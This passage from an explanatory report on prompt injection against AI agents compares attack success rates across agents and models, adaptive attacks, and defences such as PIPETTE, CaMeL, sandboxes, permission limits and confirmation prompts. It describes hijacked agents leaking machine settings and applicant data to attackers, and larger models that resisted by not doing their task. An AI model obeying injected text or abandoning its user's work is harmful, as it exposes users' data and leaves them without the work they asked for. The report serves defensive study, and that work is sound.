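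Chu's survey of April 2026 cites Maloyan and colleagues for attack success rates of 50–80% against Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, but doesn't give the versions of the models inside these products. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) combines 78 studies from 2021 to 2026 and covers the same three products. It reports a success rate above 85% against the best defences when the attacker adapts to them. If this paper is the survey's source, the 50–80% range may mix several generations of models and shouldn't be applied to a product on sale today.

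*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) reports a similar range, with 41–84% of attacks succeeding on Cursor and Copilot. The tests used 314 attack texts and models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025.

Tests on newer models mostly give lower rates, though still far from zero. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) put hostile text in code repositories, and *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) attacked agents through their skills:

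| Test | Agent and model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond the Payload* | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 25.5% of 636 |
| | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 18.1% of 320 |
| | OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | 4.7% of 316 |
| | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 9.0% of 324 |
| *SkillSafetyBench* | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 41.9% of 155 |
| | Claude Code with GLM-5.1 | 32.3% of 155 |
| | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 13.5% of 155 |

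Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded at very different rates in Codex and in OpenCode, so the software around a model seems to matter a great deal, though the OpenCode runs covered only part of the test, which may account for some of the gap. The model matters too, since attacks inside Claude Code succeeded more than twice as often on GLM-5.1 as on Opus 4.6. An assessor therefore needs results for the exact combination of agent and model that a company uses.

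*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) tested five models that were current in November 2026 by replaying attacks that people had posted on GitHub, rather than attacks written by researchers. The attacks failed on four of the models. On the fifth, a small, fast model, they succeeded about 20% of the time, mostly when the agent's job was to sort incoming bug reports. In one replay, the model contacted the attacker's server and printed the machine's settings and the user's identity. Companies tend to choose small, fast models for sorting bug reports because the model has to read every report that arrives.

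The larger models often resisted by giving no answer. Opus 5.5 did this in 22 of 43 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in 16, so an attacker who couldn't hijack the agent could still have kept it from doing its work. In another 24 runs, Sonnet finished the task and pointed out the injection, which is the result the agent's owner wants.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A static attack uses text written in advance, while in an adaptive attack the attacker revises the text in response to the defence. Static tests take little effort to run and repeat, but a real attacker has no reason to stop when a fixed list of attacks fails. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that stronger adaptive attacks got past existing defences against prompt injection.

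Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, has withstood ready-made attacks far better than attacks refined by trial and error. When He and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, ready-made attacks succeeded only 0.81% of the time. They then chose 40 hard tasks and let another language model rewrite the attack up to about 250 times for each. The better of two methods of doing this succeeded on 12.5% of the tasks. *PISmith* (2026) describes an attack program that learns by trial and error to write injections. Averaged over 13 tests, it succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 87% of the time on the first attempt and every time within ten attempts.

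Those 13 tests did not involve agents with tools, and the 40 tasks were unusually vulnerable, so the three figures don't measure the same thing. But a buyer who knew only the 0.81% figure would have a poor idea of what a persistent attacker could do.

### When more training attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers also use these attacks for training. They run an automated attacker against a model, keep every attack that works, and retrain the model to resist them. A larger collection sounds like better training material. He and colleagues checked this assumption:

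1. They set two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the model on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer managed 33.39% of the tasks and collected 4,282.
2. They retrained one copy of the model on each collection with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.
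3. They tested both copies on the 40 hard AgentDojo tasks with three attacks that neither copy had met in training. Two of the three were adaptive. For each copy they reported the attack that did best.

The copy trained on 7,132 attacks was hijacked on 19 of the 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the copy trained on 4,282.

#### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

The researchers attribute this to the attack programs repeating themselves. Once a program finds a technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it keeps earning its reward by reusing that technique. PISmith and RL-Hammer both have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording rather than technique. RL-Hammer's developers had already found that the program could satisfy its variety features by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A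 model trained on thousands of rewordings of a few techniques may learn to resist only those techniques. *AutoPI* (2026) likewise notes that most earlier attack programs aim for a high success rate, not variety of technique.

He and colleagues tested the explanation by having a language model describe the technique behind each attack, then reducing the descriptions to 32 basic techniques. Another model scored, from 0 to 1, how completely those techniques explained attacks from outside the collection. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's score stopped improving early in its run.

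They then built their own attack program, which earns an extra reward for novelty:

extra reward = S × (1 − E)

S is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. E scores how fully the techniques already collected explain the attack. A working attack that only rewords an old one has an E near 1 and earns almost nothing extra, while a working attack with E = 0.2 earns 0.8. The program reached an explanation score of about 0.60 on the same outside attacks.

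#### How far the pattern held

The researchers repeated the comparison on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second training method, in which the model copies recorded examples of correct behaviour. Each cell gives the share of the 40 tasks on which the best attack succeeded:

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | The new program's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
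| Qwen3-4B, copying | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only one gap is large. Each task accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so the other gaps are only one or two tasks and could easily be due to chance. On Llama-3.1-8B, the collections were nearly the same size, with 1,783 attacks from PISmith and 1,671 from RL-Hammer, so those results provide little evidence about the effect of size.

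The last column is better evidence that variety matters. The new program's collection gave the strongest defence in all four rows and was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B. A big collection therefore does no harm if it contains enough different techniques. But the programs also differed in other ways, and He and colleagues don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause. They also haven't checked the scoring model's judgements against human judgements.

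The 40 tasks exaggerate the danger because the researchers chose ones where simple attacks had already worked on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The adaptive attackers were weak, however. They ran on a model with only 4 billion parameters and had no instructions tailored to the new defence, so a better-equipped attacker might hijack more of the retrained models.

#### The cost in unfinished tasks

Training an agent to resist attacks can also make it complete fewer ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B finished 40.21% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks before training and only 15.46% after training to imitate examples based on RL-Hammer's attacks, so much of its apparent resistance to attacks may have come from doing less overall.

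The full PIPETTE method is designed to avoid this. It trains the agent to check whether incoming text contains an attempt to redirect it, and whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also rewards individual words in the agent's output instead of only the final result, so the agent can learn where a run went wrong. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B finished 41.24% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before any training. On the 40 hard tasks, the stronger adaptive attack's success rate fell from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B.

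### Security prompts

A company that can't retrain a model can still add security rules to the model's instructions. Roshan and Nagesh (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems*, added about 500 tokens of such rules to every agent in a multi-agent coding assistant. With single-message attacks, the failure rate fell from 19.48% to 2.60% across more than 150 scenarios. When the attacker could send several messages over the course of a conversation, failures fell only from 24 of 32 scenarios (75%) to 15 (46.88%).

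Attackers needed more exchanges to get past the rules, and they succeeded by disguising harmful requests as the ordinary programming work the assistant was built to do. A test that used only single messages would have made the system look nearly safe, even though attackers who continued the conversation still got past the rules almost half the time.

Security rules helped less in *Beyond the Payload*, where the attack was in the code repository. They lowered the attack's success rate from 25.5% to 22.3% on Codex with GPT-5.4, and from 9.0% to 4.0% on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The rules are easy to add, so a company might as well have them, but it should measure their effect on its own agent before relying on them.

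### Is training closing the gap?

The strongest evidence for optimism comes from running the same test on successive models. Attackers' success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% on Opus 4.8 to 2.0% on Opus 5. The attacks that people have posted on GitHub fail on most current models, and PIPETTE made small models much harder to hijack without making them less useful. If developers continue to make this kind of progress, an attacker will need more skill and more attempts each year.

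The opposing view is that any remaining attack success rate is too high, because a determined attacker has to succeed only once. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes an adaptive attacker's 1% success rate in Anthropic's testing as a meaningful risk.

How much the remaining rate matters depends on how much harm one success does. Suppose the online shop's assistant receives 5,000 hostile emails a year and 0.2% of them succeed, which is ten on average. If each success produces an unearned $40 refund, the shop loses $400 a year, which it may accept. But if a success lets a stranger read the staff mailbox, even one is a serious breach.

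Attacks could also succeed less evenly than the average success rate suggests, because one text that works may keep working on the same model. Testing a fixed set of attacks doesn't show whether someone will find such a text.

The results therefore support trusting newer models to resist crude, widely copied attacks, but not letting a model take an action that the owner would find unacceptable if an attacker triggered it even once.

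### Reading a vendor's claim

Imagine a vendor who advertises that its agent blocked 99.8% of 10,000 prompt injection attacks. Twenty attacks got through. If all twenty used one technique, an attacker who knows that technique may succeed nearly every time, whatever the average is. A buyer can ask:

- How many different techniques did the 10,000 attacks use? Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* recommends this question because a count of successful attacks mostly measures how busy the testers were.
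- Could the attacker revise a failed attack, and how many times? A rate for one attempt says little about an attacker with hundreds.
- How many ordinary tasks did the agent finish, both with and without an attack?
- Which model, agent software, tools and safeguards did the vendor test? A result for a coding agent doesn't carry over to one that operates a screen.
- Did the attacks arrive through every source that the buyer's agent will read, including skills and tool descriptions?
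- Who wrote the attacks and ran the test?

The buyer can also run a smaller test on the system as it will be used, with simulated attacks that have harmless goals, such as making the system send a code word to a test address. If 300 varied and independent attempts all fail, the success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%, since a system with a 1% rate would resist all 300 only about 5% of the time. The buyer needs to repeat the test whenever the model, tools or instructions change.

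## Limiting what a hijacked model can do

Even when testing shows that attacks on a system rarely succeed, it can't rule out that one will. David C therefore advises system owners to reduce both the likelihood of a prompt injection and the damage it can do. He puts most emphasis on deterministic safeguards, meaning checks in conventional code that work the same way however an attacker words the text.

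He also recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger can't grant a refund in the online shop's system, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to grant one either. The model could still pass the stranger's request to code or a person for a decision, since anyone can ask for a refund.

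The measures below run roughly from strongest to weakest. Each has a cost, and most systems need several of them.

### Leaving the model out

The safest choice is to do the task without a model. A web form that takes an order number and shows the parcel's status has no model to follow an injected instruction. However, customers can only ask what the form allows, and staff have to answer any other questions. The form also needs its own checks, like the one missing in the Instagram takeovers.

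If customers need to write in their own words, a model can translate each message into one of a few fixed actions, such as showing a link to the customer's last order. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this the action-selector pattern. The model never sees what the action returns, so hostile text in a record or on a web page can't influence it. A hostile customer can still make the model choose the wrong action, so every action on the list has to be safe for any customer to start.

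### Removing a permission or a way out

A hijacked model can't use permissions it doesn't have. For example, an assistant that only reports on orders doesn't need permission to change them. *Agentic AI and Security* recommends read-only access tokens where they are enough, and temporary rather than permanent access to a company's live data. Restricting permissions means the owner has to work out what each task needs, and the assistant will sometimes stop because it lacks a permission.

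An experiment with leaked keys shows that narrow permissions can limit what a thief does with a key. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes how Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University hid decoy keys in 300 software packages and published them. In the first round, bots used every key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, within 15 minutes, and more than half of them within one minute. Bots also emptied the balances of unrestricted OpenAI and Anthropic accounts, but they never used a restricted key to run a model. The experiment did not involve a hijacked model, and a thief might still find other uses for a restricted key. But the bots' speed suggests that owners should restrict keys in advance, since they may not have time to cancel a leaked one.

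An owner can also divide a job so that no single session has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. In an example from *Agentic AI and Security*, a programmer needs help with a fault in some messaging software:

1. The agent reads the project's code and the official documentation, then writes a research plan.
2. The programmer reads the plan and gives it to a new session that can search the web but can't see the code.
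3. The programmer reads the results and gives them to a session that works on the code.

This takes longer than letting one agent do everything. The results also bring text from the web into the last session, so the programmer has to notice anything hostile in them. The last session can do less harm if it has no internet access.

Blocking every route by which data can leave is difficult, as the repairs to ChatGPT showed. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50674 · Docker · Docker Sandboxes* (2026) describes a similar gap in a product that runs coding agents in isolation. The product used a list to restrict which websites an agent could contact, but it didn't apply the list when the agent looked up a site's name. An attacker who controlled a domain could therefore receive data that the agent included in the name it looked up, even if the agent never opened the site.

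### Why a sandbox isn't enough

An agent in a sandbox often still needs to log in to outside services. Docker Sandboxes, the product with the name-lookup flaw, runs each coding agent in its own small virtual machine. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that the product normally keeps keys out of that machine by giving the agent only a placeholder. When the agent contacts a service such as Anthropic's, a proxy on the developer's computer replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

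Peyton Kennedy of the security firm Endor Labs found a way to obtain the key without escaping from the sandbox. The attack goes through a kit, a package that configures an agent and that someone other than Docker may have written. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, which relays a report by BleepingComputer, describes the mechanism:

1. The developer approves a kit, and Docker records which internet addresses may receive the key.
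2. An attacker who controls the kit publishes an update that names a different address.
3. The next time the kit runs, Docker checks that the developer approved the service but not that they approved the address.
4. The proxy sends the real key to the attacker's server without asking the developer.

The log recorded only that Docker had allowed the connection, not that the proxy had added a key to it, so an administrator who read the log later would have seen nothing unusual.

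According to PCQuest, the flaw was present from version 0.43.0 until 0.55.0 and affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Kennedy demonstrated it with a test key, and the published findings don't confirm that attackers have used it widely. A thief with an AI key could run up the owner's bill, and one with a GitHub token might also get into private code, depending on the token's permissions. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026. The proxy now checks the approved addresses and treats an approval that lists no address as if it didn't exist.

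The proxy was a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler, because it used the developer's keys for whoever had last changed the kit. Since the mistake was in conventional code, Docker could fix it by adding a check. Developers still have to install the update and replace any key that may have leaked.

A flaw in Amazon's tools for running agents had a similar result. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that researchers at the security firm BeyondTrust used a specially written package name to run a command inside the sandbox. The command did not escape the sandbox, but it could read the temporary AWS credentials attached to the sandbox. The permissions of those credentials determined what an attacker could do next. BeyondTrust recommends attaching no credentials if the code doesn't need AWS.

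### Checking actions in ordinary code

The owner can put conventional code between the model and the tools it still needs. The code checks each call the model proposes against records that outsiders can't write to. In the refund dispute described earlier, the code would reject the buyer's inflated claim because it exceeds the amount in the order record.

Someone has to write a rule for each action and update it when the business changes. A rule can't check facts that have no record, such as whether a vase arrived broken. It can also be incomplete, as Docker's was when it covered the service but not the address. But David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack over several attempts, so a log of rejected calls may reveal it before it succeeds.

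*APEX* tries to avoid needing separate rules for every task. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the system turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and where each detail may come from. It then blocks any outward action that doesn't fit the contract. It also replaces some pieces of outside text with unique markers. If a marker turns up in a proposed payment or email, the agent has used that text where the request didn't authorise it.

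When its developers tested APEX, no attacks succeeded on five of six benchmarks, and 0.56% succeeded on the sixth. The guarantee depends on the contract matching what the user meant. APEX also can't help if the user has authorised an action whose content the attacker controls, as in the earlier email thread example.

### Separating the reader from the planner

Another approach is to keep outsiders' text away from the model that chooses the actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful effects. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

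| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | A model picks from fixed actions and doesn't see the results | In a user's request, make the model pick the wrong action |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the details of a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
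| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | Change the values that the reading model returns |
| Code-then-execute | A model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading models | Change the values that pass through the program |
| Context-minimization | The system removes the user's words before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

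A fixed plan can still be dangerous if its tools are too flexible. In one of the ten case studies, an assistant that tidies a user's files commits to two ordinary commands, one to find files and one to move them. Text in a file could make it find confidential documents and move them to a public network drive. A safer version has a separate model read each file and choose from fixed categories, so hostile text can only cause its own file to be put in the wrong place.

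All six patterns prevent an agent from doing arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limit because they think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. The patterns are therefore better suited to a company that knows which tasks its agent needs to do than to one that wants an agent to do whatever an employee asks.

#### How CaMeL works

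CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is a detailed version of code-then-execute. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. A planning model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the address in it and sends the reminder.
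2. Conventional code runs the program. It stores the email with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
3. The program passes the email to a second model, which has no tools and has to return an email address.
4. The code stores the address without showing it to the planning model. The address inherits the email's labels.
5. Before the reminder goes out, a policy written in code examines the tool call, its details and their labels. If the user's settings don't list the address as trusted, the system can ask the user or refuse.

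Suppose the email contains hidden instructions to forward the whole mailbox. The planning model never reads the email, so the program's steps don't change. Hidden text could still make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, but the policy check would detect that the address came from an untrusted email.

The labels and policies correct a weakness in the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. That pattern stops the attacker from adding a step, but it doesn't check where Bob's address came from, so the message could go to the attacker.

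#### What CaMeL costs

In tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL stops the attacks, but the measured loss of useful work varies. In the agent data injection study, the strict version cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. He and colleagues, who compared CaMeL with their own defence, AttriGuard, found a smaller loss of about 20%, but CaMeL used roughly five times as many tokens as an agent with no defence. In the tests in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and the agent finished 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 with SecureClaw's defence.

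The studies used different models and versions of CaMeL, which probably explains much of the difference. AttriGuard and SecureClaw are also competing defenses, and their developers had to adapt CaMeL to their own tests or run it themselves. But it makes sense that CaMeL would finish fewer tasks, because the planning model has to write the whole program before the documents have been read. An agent that can change its plan after reading an email is more useful, but that ability also makes it easier to hijack. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than prompts or filters, because it has to write programs.

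CaMeL's developers say that it doesn't fully solve prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users may get too many approval requests.

#### Several agents, whole plans and screens

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes text to another. They gave three agents CaMeL and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent searched a database that contained a hostile instruction, and the coordinating agent put the result into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the hostile instruction and the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

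Each agent had followed its own plan, but the untrusted text had become a trusted request as it passed between them. Under a mild assumption, this weakness provably exists in any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data. The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the data separately and keeps the data away from the next agent's planning model, much as a parameterised query separates a command from a customer's name.

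In the paper's tests with several agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two rates are almost the same, so the paper's own attack is better evidence that the guarantee can fail than that it often does. Multi-CaMeL also reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly for the strongest models. CaMeL on each agent stopped OMNI-LEAK in all five trials, because the database agent couldn't add a search of the private table to its plan.

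A policy that looks at one tool call at a time can also miss a problem with the plan as a whole. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of a rule that every security incident must have a ticket, which someone has to resolve or escalate before the work ends. CaMeL can't naturally express a rule about something that must happen later. CaMeLoT checks the program for such rules before any tool runs. One of its rules for payments is

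AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means that the rule holds at every point on every possible path through the program. The rest means that a payment can go ahead only if neither the recipient nor the amount came from a tainted source. If the program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes the path that breaks it, and the planning model tries again. The check simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe programs.

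Agents that operate a computer through its screen pose another difficulty, because even a plan made in advance depends on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL to these agents and adds a second check of what the screen shows. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice still got past the extra checks in some formats. The attacker didn't have to change the plan, because it already included closing a cookie notice.

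### Asking a person to confirm

A confirmation prompt pauses the agent before an action until a person approves it. It suits rare actions with serious effects, such as paying a new supplier. It slows the work down, and people who see many prompts stop reading them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that users can easily check an email assistant's draft on a computer, but that checking it through a voice assistant is much harder. Even a careful reader may miss private data if an attacker has made the assistant hide it in invisible characters.

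An approval prompt fails if it doesn't show what will happen. Claude in Chrome's prompt, for instance, didn't show which button Claude would click. Even an accurate prompt can fail. Docker, which sells a competing safeguard, describes a flaw in Cursor that Pillar Security disclosed on 14 January 2026. The prompt correctly displayed a normally harmless command, but an attacker could change what the command did before the developer approved it. For the approval to protect the developer, the software also has to run the command in an environment that the agent couldn't have altered.

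Forged facts can also make human approval fail. In the code review attack described earlier, a person who approves the merge relies on the same forged record as the model. Conventional code should therefore write the approval prompt and fetch its facts from the original records. For the disputed refund, it could show the requested amount beside the one in the order record, so that a busy employee can easily see the difference.

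Owners sometimes exempt messages to coworkers because the data stays inside the company. Beurer-Kellner et al. warn that an attacker could use such a message to ask a coworker to approve something dangerous or ignore a security alert.

### Filtering what the model reads

Filters that block hostile text or mark outside text as data are easy to add and can stop widely copied attacks. They are last on this list because attackers can keep trying new wording, and if a filter misses an attack, the hijacked model still has all its permissions.

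An injection described by He and colleagues got past a detector called PromptArmor by presenting the theft of a company's Slack messages as a routine step for new employees. In their strongest test, the attacker knew how the defence worked and could revise the text many times. Defences that had done well against ready-made attacks let through between 29.5% and 82.0% of these attacks. AttriGuard, which runs the agent again with the commands in outside text weakened and blocks tool calls that don't recur, let through 6.6% on Gemini 2.5. It still depends on how a model reacts to text, and He and colleagues don't claim that it is provably secure.

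A filter that checks the subject of a request can also fail when a message mixes subjects. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues imagine a furniture shop whose chatbot answers only questions about furniture. If a customer combines a question about a sofa with an unrelated request, the filter has to accept or reject the whole message, and it may accept it.

Even exact rules can be incomplete. Amazon tried to block dangerous package names with a list of forbidden characters. BeyondTrust bypassed it, and then bypassed the stricter rule that replaced it. Listing permitted values is usually safer than listing forbidden ones, but few owners could list every email a customer might send.

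### The shop assistant, repaired

The online shop can keep most of its assistant's useful work by making five changes:

| Change | What an attacker loses | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the link tool. Code fetches stock figures from a fixed list of supplier pages on a schedule | A way to send data to a website | The assistant can't follow a customer's tracking link or look up a new supplier |
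| Code sends mail only to the customer's email address on file | Control over who receives a reply | The assistant can't write to suppliers or reply to a customer's other address |
| Each request gives access to one customer's records and never to the staff mailbox | Other customers' orders and the staff's mail | The assistant can't list everyone who bought a faulty lamp or look up what an employee promised by email |
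| Code checks each refund against the order and pays it only to the original card | Inflated or repeated refunds | Claims that the records can't settle wait for staff |
| Code changes an email or delivery address only after the customer confirms through the old email address | A way to redirect mail or parcels | A customer who has lost the old mailbox needs help from staff |

The refund code checks that the order belongs to the customer, that the refund is no more than they paid minus any earlier refund, and that the warehouse has received the returned item. If a customer says a vase arrived broken and there is nothing worth sending back, an employee decides whether to issue the refund.

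The assistant still reads customer mail, reviews and supplier pages, because an answer about a lamp may draw on all three. It now has three actions instead of four, so the number of paths from outside text to an action falls from 12 to 9. The remaining paths are also less dangerous, because code checks every refund and address change.

The number of paths that can carry data to a destination the attacker chooses falls from 12 to 0. The assistant can still email private data, but only to the address on file, which injected text can't change. A reply to a customer could also leak data through an image or link, as EchoLeak did with an image in Copilot. The shop's code therefore sends plain text and removes every web address except the shop's own.

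#### When the attacker is a customer

Even with those paths closed, the shop needs the limit of one customer per request. Suppose a thief buys a $5 mug, gives the shop a real email address, and then writes to the assistant with an instruction to include all of last week's orders in its reply. The reply goes to the address on file, as the rule requires, but that address is the thief's. If the assistant could read every order, it might send them all.

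With the limit in place, the thief can get only the record of the mug. Conventional code has to choose the customer before the model reads the message, because the message could otherwise make the model choose someone else. The shop should also start each request with an empty context, or the context might still contain the previous customer's order.

A thief might instead forge another customer's address as the sender. The code would then open that customer's records, but the reply would go to the real customer. The thief could start a refund only if the warehouse had received a return, and the money would go back to the original card.

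A hostile review could still make the assistant give customers a false phone number, which they might trust because the email really came from the shop. The shop could reduce this risk by having the assistant choose from prepared replies, but its answers to unusual questions would be less helpful.
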